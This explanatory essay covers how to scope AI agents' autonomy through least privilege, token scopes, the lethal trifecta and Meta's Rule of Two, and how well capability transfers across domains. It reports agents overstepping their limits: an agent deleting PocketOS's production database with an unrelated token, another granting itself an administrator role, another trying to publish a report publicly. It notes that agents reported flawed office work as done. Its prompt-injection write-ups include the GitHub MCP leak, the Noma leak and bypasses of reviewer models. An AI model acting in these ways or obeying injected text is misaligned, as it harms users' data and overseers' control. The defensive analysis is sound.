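# How finely to scope the autonomy given to AI agents

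## What an autonomy grant is and what its scope covers

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a shell command, a database query or an email sender. Any organisation that uses an agent has to decide which actions the agent may take on its own and which need a person's approval. An autonomy grant is a decision that the agent may take certain actions without asking. Its scope is the actions, resources, circumstances and period of time that the grant covers. The scope can be as narrow as one command in one folder for one hour, or as broad as everything the agent's passwords and keys give it access to. Computer security has dealt with the same problem for people and ordinary programs since at least the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

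### How an agent acts

The model itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text becomes action. The software around the model, called the harness, shows it a list of tool definitions. The model writes a structured call, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. Since the tool calls pass through the harness, it is an obvious place to enforce permissions.

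Surapani and colleagues also distinguish between the person who makes a request, the operator who configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services that carry out the request. This distinction matters because an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request. For example, an agent asked for last month's sales figures might have a database login that also permits deleting tables, even though nobody has delegated that authority to it.

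### Access and autonomy

An agent's access is what its credentials and environment let it reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines this more precisely. A permission is a pair of one operation and one resource, such as reading the issues in a particular repository. An agent's "effective authority" at a given moment, *A*, is the set of all pairs it can carry out, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. An autonomy grant, *G*, is the set of pairs the agent may carry out without asking. The agent can act unsupervised only on the pairs in both sets, *A* ∩ *G*, and an organisation can shrink this overlap by reducing the agent's access or narrowing the grant.

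An agent can have full access to a system without any autonomy. For example, a database administrator might run an agent on the live database under her own login, in a harness that waits for her to approve each statement before running it. Catching a harmful statement then depends on how carefully she reads.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is an example of the opposite case. OpenAI gives it two separate controls. The sandbox mode sets system-enforced limits on which files and networks the agent's actions can reach, and the approval policy sets when the agent must ask for approval. A user can confine Codex to writing in its workspace and set approvals to "never", which gives it narrow access but complete autonomy within that space. A user can also turn off both the approvals and the sandbox limits, and OpenAI labels the sandbox setting that does the latter "danger-full-access".

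The size of the sandbox determines how often an agent's actions need review. In a snapshot of internal use that OpenAI describes as illustrative, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to a reviewer model, a separate AI model that approves or blocks proposed actions in place of a person, and it approved 713 of them. The exact numbers should not be given much weight, but the proportion shows how a well-chosen limit on access can remove the need to decide on most actions individually.

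Limiting what an agent can access and requiring a person to approve its actions are not interchangeable protections, even when both are meant to prevent the same action. If something misleads the agent, a properly enforced access limit still works, but an approval requirement works only if the approver notices the problem.

### The dimensions of scope

A grant can be narrow in one respect and very wide in another. The table lists the respects that matter for agents, with an example of each extreme.

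| Dimension | Narrow | Wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | the issue-listing tool only | every tool on the server |
| Operation | read | read, write and administer |
| Argument or resource | one repository | every repository the user can reach |
| Data returned | the average of a column | every row |
| Task or domain | summarising issues | any office work |
| Platform | an isolated cloud container | an employee's own laptop |
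| Duration | twenty minutes | until somebody revokes it |
| Model version | the version the organisation tested | whatever the vendor serves today |
| Delegation to sub-agents | none | any helper the agent starts |

Permission to use a tool can also determine which resources the agent may use it on. The GitHub MCP Server lets agents work with GitHub, the code-hosting service, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. An operator can enable single tools, groups of tools or all of them, and a read-only switch removes the tools that make changes even if the operator has asked for them by name (GitHub, 2026). But the tool that reads an issue takes the repository's name as an argument, so an operator who permits that tool permits it on every repository the credential covers, unless another rule checks the argument.

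*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes limits on the data returned, such as an owner letting others see only the average value in a file, or only the salaries under $15,000. It also notes that someone might work out individual entries from enough statistics. Some GitHub tools have similar parameters, such as the number of lines to return from a log. But the agent normally sets those parameters itself, so they save space and restrict nothing unless the harness fixes their values.

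Saltzer and Schroeder's list also included duration, with the example of access on weekdays between nine and four. Parkinson and colleagues propose basing duration on the type of operation. They give each class of operation a weight, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and divide a constant by that weight to get the maximum length of a temporary permission. With a constant of 60 minutes, an agent could hold read access for an hour, write access for twenty minutes and administrative access for just under seven. The paper acknowledges that the weights are policy choices rather than measurements, but their ordering is sensible.

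The model version is easy to leave out of a grant's scope. The form on which a GitHub user creates an access token (a string that works like a password for software) has fields for the repositories, the permissions and the expiry date, but not for the model that will use the token. The organisation's confidence presumably rests on how a particular model behaves. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, points out that a vendor's update can change a hosted model's behaviour without the customer's knowledge. Noyan is writing about a model that decides on permissions, but the point applies equally to the agent that uses them.

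If the operator doesn't limit delegation, an agent can use it to get around all its other limits. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to read private code can still gain access to it by starting a helper that is. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues propose that sub-agents share their parent's allowance and inherit its restrictions. OpenAI applies a similar rule to ordinary programs that Codex starts, such as package managers and test runners, which run inside the same sandbox as Codex.

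People also set scope without quite meaning to. When Codex asks for approval, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Approving the type creates a new autonomy grant, which the user makes in a couple of seconds, probably wanting to get on with the task.

### Least privilege, and why organisations settled for roles

The standard advice in computer security is least privilege, one of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs able to interfere with one another, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. The principle is a rule against over-grants, which are permissions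 the task does not need. The opposite mistake is an under-grant, which withholds a permission the task does need.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, psychological acceptability, can conflict with least privilege. It requires a protection mechanism to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. If they must translate what they want into a very different specification language, they will make errors. A scheme with four hundred tiny permissions could satisfy least privilege perfectly but be too hard to use correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and that seems the right way to treat both of these.

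In practice organisations came to set permissions by role rather than for each single job. Administrators used to write a list of permissions for each user, and *Role Based Access Control*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes that work as costly and prone to error. In 1992 David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the alternative, in which the organisation attaches permissions to roles such as teller or nurse and then assigns people to the roles. By 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under such a system.

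NIST presented roles as a step towards least privilege, and compared with what came before they were. NIST's *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, a bulletin from December 1995, noted that in less precise systems the principle was "often difficult or costly to achieve", so that people in a job category might hold more than they needed. But a role still has to cover everything its holder might do in the job. On a given afternoon most of it is surplus. Noyan's explanation for why enterprises stopped there is simple: nobody could re-provision a person for every task, because each change took human time and coordination. (For an agent, whose task arrives as text, software could in principle compute the permissions each time.)

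The surplus of permissions is large. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Organisations have tolerated this partly because the holders never use most of the excess. This is less reassuring with agents, because they read text written by strangers. That text may contain a prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction meant to redirect the agent. Whoever wrote the instruction then has access to permissions that an employee would never have thought to use.

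### One token, forty tools

Parkinson and colleagues work through an example that shows most of these problems. A coding agent connects to GitHub through the MCP server, using a classic personal access token with the "repo" permission. The agent can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. The user asks it to summarise the open issues of one repository, which requires only two read-only tools on that repository.

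A prompt injection can exploit the difference. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent's token already allowed every step, so the attack didn't require a stolen password.

The classic token is too coarse for the task. According to GitHub's documentation for the server, listing, reading and editing issues all require the same "repo" permission, as does opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The server hides tools that a classic token's permissions do not cover, a feature that GitHub (2026) announced in January. But if the token has "repo", this filter cannot separate the tools that read issues from the ones that edit them.

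An operator could instead start the server with only the two reading tools enabled. This helps, but the token's permissions stay the same. If the agent also has a shell and can read the file that stores the token, its effective authority still includes every repository.

The better fix is a fine-grained token. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that users can restrict these to chosen repositories, to read or write access for each kind of content, and to a fixed lifetime. A token limited to reading the repository in question would have prevented the attack. However, the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. The user has to create or edit a token for each change. GitHub caps fine-grained tokens at 50 per user, and they do not yet work for some ordinary purposes, such as contributing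 to a public project the user doesn't belong to. Someone who needs a token for one of those purposes will probably go back to the classic token.

### Does a good record in one place count in the next?

Suppose the agent has worked in one repository for some months and done well. How far that record supports giving it autonomy in a second repository, in the tool that deploys code to customers, or in the user's mailbox depends on transfer, the degree to which behaviour shown in one tool, domain or platform also holds in another. The second repository changes only the resource. The deployment tool changes the operation and how much harm a mistake can do. The mailbox changes nearly everything, and anyone can put text into it.

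The case for a narrow grant is that an agent's record covers only the situations it has met. If it has worked only in a repository with no hostile text, months of good work there are no evidence of how it handles hostile text. A narrow grant also limits the loss if the organisation has judged wrongly. And agents do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

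One argument for a broad answer is that the second repository involves the same model, harness and tools, so the agent's record in the first is evidence of how it will behave in the second. A grant too narrow for the task also makes the task fail or produces another request for approval, which people may approve without scrutiny. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Separate records would also take longer to build. The user in Parkinson and colleagues' worked example has 50 repositories, and an organisation that required a record for each would spread the agent's work over 50 histories, most of them too short to justify trusting it.

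## Drawing the boundary by consequence and by combination

A user with 50 repositories does not need 50 separate grants if a mistake would do about the same harm in each. A boundary is worth drawing where the possible harm changes, and tool names are a poor guide to where that happens.

### Why tool names make poor boundaries

Permission to use a single tool can cover actions with very different consequences. A shell, for example, runs whatever command the agent gives it, whether that lists a folder or deletes it. Limiting the permission to one program within the shell often doesn't restrict the agent much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of those rules allow anything run through Python, which Anthropic treats as practically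 the same as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the repository it targets. Using `git push` to upload code to the team's private repository is routine, but using it to upload the same code to a public one is a leak.

Conversely, two tools can do the same harm. The programmer Simon Willison describes how researchers tested Antigravity, Google's coding environment. Its file-reading tools would not open a file of passwords, so the agent read the file through the shell. A grant that excluded the file-reading tools but allowed the shell would not have protected the passwords.

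Sorting actions by type of operation works better, but it still groups together actions with very different consequences. Parkinson and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud service classes every action as list, read, tagging, write or permissions management. This puts deleting a database in the same class as correcting a typo in it, and reading the salary file in the same class as reading the lunch menu.

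### Four questions to ask about an action

The first question is whether someone can undo the action. If so, the harm from a mistake is roughly limited to the work of noticing and reversing it. Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as much as on the action. For example, the same deletion may be permanent on one service and recoverable for two days on another.

The boundary also depends on who else the action affects. Anthropic describes an agent on the company's own network that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. A reviewer model blocked the commands. Killing a process is an ordinary operation, but it was dangerous here because of how many processes were involved and whose work they were doing.

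An action can also send data out of the organisation. This needs its own question because people may not notice an action that changes nothing internally, and they can't take back a secret once an outsider has read it. In another case at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

Finally, the action may change the agent's own permissions. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Such an action does no immediate harm, but it changes the answers to the other three questions for everything the agent does afterwards, so an organisation that allows it loses control over the scope of the other permissions it has granted.

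All the actions in this table could go through the same shell.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who else does it affect? | Does data leave? | Does it change the agent's permissions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrite a scratch file | yes | nobody | no | no |
| Push code to the team's private repository | yes | the team | no | no |
| Push the same code to a public repository | not once somebody has copied it | anyone whose data is in it | yes | no |
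| Delete a production database | only from a backup or within an undo period | customers | no | no |
| Give the agent an administrator role | yes, if somebody notices | everyone the role reaches | not by itself | yes |

Microsoft gave similar advice in July 2026: separate reading from writing, and require an extra approval for deletions, exports and changes of privilege.

### The same error rate at two prices

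The average loss per action is the error rate *p* multiplied by the cost of an error *L*. For example, if an agent gets 1% of its edits wrong and each bad edit costs $10 to revert, the loss averages $0.10 per edit. At the same error rate, if each wrong deletion costs $50,000, the loss averages $500 per deletion.

Suppose that letting the agent act without asking saves $2 of someone's time per action. Autonomy is then worth granting when the expected loss per action, *pL*, is below $2, so the agent may be wrong in up to 20% of edits but in only one in 25,000 deletions. An agent with a 1% error rate is well within the limit for edits but exceeds the limit for deletions by a factor of 250. Showing that an agent met the deletion limit would also take far more runs than most organisations could collect.

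Making deletions reversible can be cheaper than finding a more reliable agent. Suppose the service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, someone catches 95% of wrong deletions in that time, and each recovery costs $50. A wrong deletion then costs about $2,550 on average, and the average loss per deletion falls from $500 to about $25. That is still more than the $2 saving, but the reduction requires no change to the model.

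Averages can mislead in two ways. First, if a company cannot survive a $50,000 loss, a thousand small savings do not justify risking one, so some actions should stay outside the grant whatever the average. Second, *p* is the error rate in ordinary work. An attacker picks the most harmful action available and keeps rewording the instruction until it succeeds, so the error rate under attack may be much higher than 1%.

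### A token for domain names that could delete a database

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It deleted the volume using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task.

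The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names. Crane complains that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. The company's reply, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that this token covered the whole account and that narrower ones existed, though Railway's process did not make it obvious which to choose. The narrower tokens he lists cover one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. (A separate login scheme for outside applications offers finer permissions.)

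A narrower token of this kind might not have helped. A workspace token would still have reached the database, and a token for the production environment alone probably would have too. PocketOS would have needed a production token if the domain names belonged to its live service. Both tokens limit which resources an agent can reach, but the missing limit was on which operations it could perform. A token that could only change domain names would have prevented the deletion, as would a sandbox that kept the agent from reading the file containing the token.

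Removing a "delete" tool from the agent's list would have made no difference, because the agent sent its request as an ordinary web call. Cursor's written instructions against destructive commands also made no difference.

Railway instead extended its 48-hour period for undoing deletions to requests from programs (Railway, 2026). Those requests used to take effect at once, although deletions made in the dashboard could always be undone. The change protects customers whose tokens are still too broad, provided that someone notices the deletion in time.

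### Grants that are safe only apart

An organisation could ask all four questions about every action and still create a dangerous agent. Suppose it lets an agent read bug reports from the public, read its private code, and post public comments. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger write a bug report that leads the agent to copy private code into a public comment.

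Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they can let the agent do things that nobody approved. Forty tools make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, too many to check by hand. It is more practical to label each permission with the few properties that are dangerous in combination, then check which labels the agent holds.

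*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) provides the best-known set of labels: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place an instruction in the untrusted content that leads the agent to read the private data and send it out. The attack works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's text as a single sequence and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. If any one of the three is missing, the attacker cannot complete the theft.

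The external channel is easy to overlook. When an image loads from a website or the user clicks a link, a request goes to that site, and the request can carry stolen text. Access to a mailbox gives an agent all three properties, because anyone can write to it, it contains private messages, and the agent can send mail from it.

### Two leaks of private repositories

The GitHub leak described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) depended on all three properties. The user asked the agent only to look at a public repository's open issues, but one of them contained a planted instruction. The agent then copied private details, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public pull request.

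A narrower token would have stopped this, and so would the rule that Invariant Labs proposes, which limits an agent to one repository per session. Vetting the tools would not have helped, because they were all genuine and worked as intended. The user could not rely on approval prompts either, because although the application asks about each step by default, many users choose "always allow".

GitHub has since added a filter that blocks passwords and keys in tool calls involving public repositories, but it would not have blocked the leaked salary.

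Making the agent read-only would have stopped the pull request, but a second leak, which the security company Noma demonstrated in 2026, is good evidence that read-only access is not safe. Noma tested GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let an agent respond automatically to events in a repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent could read issues, post comments, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Someone with no account in the organisation could open a public issue and have the agent publish a private file in its reply.

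The agent never had to change any code, so removing its write access to code would not have helped. Letting it read only the public repository would have prevented the leak. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub also had guardrails meant to stop this, but they failed once the researchers varied their wording.

Both leaks were researchers' demonstrations. Attackers are trying too, however: Microsoft (2026) observed attempted injections in public repositories that use agents from several vendors.

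### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers any lasting change, such as deleting a file or paying a bill, so the rule is broader than the trifecta, which is only about stolen data. Under Meta's rule, if a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to validate what it does.

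Meta gives the example of an email assistant. The assistant can drop A by reading only mail from trusted senders, or drop B by working in a test account with nothing sensitive in it. It can also keep both and drop C, sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most people would want the last version, because an email assistant that ignores mail from strangers or can't access the mailbox is not much use.

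An agent may also change which two properties it has. It could start by searching the internet with no access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to those systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the instructions it read on the internet are still in its context.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule. He then objected on Hacker News, commenting as simonw, that A and C together can do harm even without private data. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may damage whatever it can change.

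The PocketOS deletion shows another gap in the rule. Neither side's account mentions any hostile text. The agent had access to sensitive systems (B) and the ability to change state (C), which the rule allows together, and it made a damaging mistake. Meta does say that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege. An organisation therefore needs to check both the consequences of single actions and the combination of capabilities, because either check alone would pass some agents that fail the other.

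### Tasks that seem to need all three

Many useful agents need all three properties. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents that review proposed code changes. They must read text from outside contributors, they hold a token for the repository, and they post comments that every contributor can see. Meta itself expects some popular uses to be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

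A task that needs some private data rarely needs all of it, so the objection is weaker than it looks. The agent in Noma's test had to read and answer public issues, which didn't require access to the company's private repositories. The task seemed to need all three properties when access was scoped by whole tools, but it needs only two once the organisation scopes the data by repository.

Some tasks need all three properties. One example from Parkinson and colleagues is moving private code into a public repository. They build the Rule of Two into a scheme for pricing permissions, and they point out that starting a new session doesn't help if it picks up the same three properties. Either a trusted step has to clean the material before a separate session publishes it, or the owner has to approve that particular transfer.

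Approval is a weak safeguard if people give it routinely. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so people might refuse more often when their own data is at stake. Even so, an organisation that relies on approval for the dangerous combination should keep the requests rare enough that people read them.

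The evidence does not yet support another response, that models have become good enough at resisting injection. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attack attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, where a reviewer model checks each action, and none succeeded. That is a strong result, but only for the attacks tested. Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation, and reports that within three weeks the researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past the same safeguard. Rehberger's attack worked in three or four of every five runs. That sample is too small for a general success rate, as Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, but it shows that attacks can succeed even though none of the 720 did.

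Willison summarises a 2025 study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 earlier published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of the 12. Fixed tests measure how well a defence stops the attacks they include, but they are a much weaker guide to how well it stops an attacker who can keep trying.

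Willison argues that if one property has to go, external communication is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent useless. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing requests, though OpenAI's head of security acknowledges that it removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, also restricted outgoing data, to a list of approved web domains. Researchers found that Anthropic's own domain was on the list and that an attacker could receive stolen files through an account there. The list was too coarse because the harm depended on whose account at the domain received the data.

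When a task needs all three properties, the organisation can still tie them to the same person. A support agent might read a customer's message, look up only that customer's record, and reply only to the address on file. A malicious sender could then extract little beyond what they were already entitled to see. They could still cause harm if the agent can issue refunds, so refunds would need a limit or an approval. This arrangement doesn't work for a general email assistant, because the mailbox contains messages from many people. The assistant can read and draft on its own, but someone should check what it sends to strangers.

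## Checking whether capability carries over to another tool or domain

Suppose an agent has edited code for three months and got 2% of its edits wrong. Its owner now wants it to update customer records through a sales system's web page. She has worked out that the time saved outweighs the harm as long as at most 5% of the updates are wrong. She still needs the agent's error rate on the sales system, which isn't in its coding record.

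It is tempting to reason that models which are good at one thing tend to be good at others. This is broadly true, but it is a claim about differences between models. If one model beats another at coding, it will probably beat it at updating records too. The owner needs to know something else, which is how often her own agent will get a record right. These invented figures show how the general claim can hold while the agent fails at the new job:

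| Model | Code edits correct | Customer records correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 31% |
| B | 80% | 42% |
| C | 90% | 49% |
| D | 98% | 60% |

The two columns rank the models identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so someone could use the coding scores to pick the right model for the sales system. But model D gets 2% of code edits wrong and 40% of customer records, which is eight times the owner's limit. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it depends only on how each score differs from its own column's average. Subtracting 20 points from every figure in the right-hand column would leave it at 0.99.

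### Evidence for a general ability

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which uses results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for a similar index built only from maths benchmarks. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each model gets one ability, which has to account for all its answers.

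There is some evidence that ability is general in this sense. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared: the Capabilities Index, the maths index and a measure of how long a task models can complete. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI warns that the first three measures lean heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Some of what looks like general ability may therefore come from developers training for the same kinds of task.

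Even if ability were perfectly general, the owner couldn't get her error rate from the formula alone. With *a* = 1, a model of ability 3 has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 62% chance for one of difficulty 2.5. She may know her model's ability, *θ*, from a public index, but nobody has measured the difficulty, *b*, for her sales system.

### Humanity's First Exam

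Both patterns in the invented table also appear in real data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models without tools on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also calculated a much stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that score. The drop is so large because even occasional errors lower the score sharply. If a model gets a question right in five of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is one in three.

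The strict scores vary a great deal by type of question. Four of the 18 models illustrate the range:

| Model | Maths and algorithms | Vision | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 67.9% | 25 points |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 47.9% | 45 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 51.5% | 24 points |

Across all 18 models, the correlation between maths and vision scores is about 0.87, so a general ability seems to contribute to both. Among the nine best models, the ones most deployers would choose between, the correlation falls to about 0.73. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen have the same maths score but are 20 points apart on vision, so Gemini 4 Hydrogen's maths score was not even a rough guide to its vision score.

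Experience with human workers is a poor guide to which domains a model will handle well. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and algorithms (76%), while the models did best on maths and worst on vision. More reasoning doesn't even out the models' performance across domains either. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score by 42 points on maths and only 3 on vision.

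The original questions and their variants were about equally hard, so a model's average score carried over well between near-copies of a task. Individual failures were much harder to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four variants and got the other three right every time. An agent's record in one repository may therefore predict its error rate in a very similar one fairly well, but not which tasks will fail.

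The absolute scores are lower than models would get on easy questions chosen at random, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered wrongly.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared horizons across nine benchmarks. The best models at the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes for software, maths contests and science questions, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent operates web pages and desktop programs.

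METR's statistical model can be used to estimate how a gap like that affects a single task. The log-odds of success are *β* log₂(*h*/*t*), where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the task's length and *β* is about 0.6. If the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, a ten-minute task has an 88% chance of success in software and a 20% chance in computer use. An organisation that had watched an agent do ten-minute coding tasks and then trusted it with ten-minute computer-use tasks would have seen it fail at about 80% of them.

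Those figures are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents saw only as screenshots. The best models scored 98%. With code tools instead of the browser, they scored about 2 points more at a half to a third of the cost. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen, and the agents usually still reported the work as done.

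Other computer work is still harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, another test of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the models that scored 98% on office tasks from screenshots, but it scored 51.5% on the vision questions above. Skill with screens is evidently too broad a category to base a grant of autonomy on.

In software, models' time horizons have become too long to measure reliably with the tasks METR was using. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. In the same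 update, models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

The trend in these measurements is more reliable than the level, but a deployer depends on the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

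Predictions for real work can be much less accurate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons at 80% success predicted from models' scores on Epoch's index with figures from inside two AI companies. The predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is partly due to real tasks being messier than benchmark tasks, not just to the change of domain, but a deployer faces that messiness too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch gave six models some of its own work, including the top two on its index, none met the standard it expects of employees.

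A 50% horizon describes average performance across tasks, so an agent's success rate on any one task of that length can be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. An organisation whose agent repeats a few fixed tasks could therefore have a success rate close to 0% or 100%, and it can find out which by running those tasks several times.

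### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how safe it is to leave them unsupervised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | five runs of each task |
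| Robustness | whether performance survives reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools | five rewordings of each task, renamed fields, and tool faults with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | the agent's own rating after each task |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | another model's review of the record |

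They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that earlier work had verified as free of errors. Accuracy rose considerably over that period. Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

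Part of that lag may come from how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, and an agent that succeeds in four of the five gets 0.36. A model that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it therefore scores lower on consistency, although most users would call it more reliable. The definition is still relevant to autonomy, because a person can leave a task the agent always fails out of the grant but will include one it fails only one time in five.

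On τ-bench, newer models had generally become better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, but on GAIA they had not, and some of the most recent were worse. So an organisation might let a customer-service agent act alone whenever it reports high confidence, and find that the same rule fails when the agent does open-ended research. The models tested go up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may well do better, but the difference between the two benchmarks is a reason to retest such a rule in each new domain.

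### The same model in a different harness

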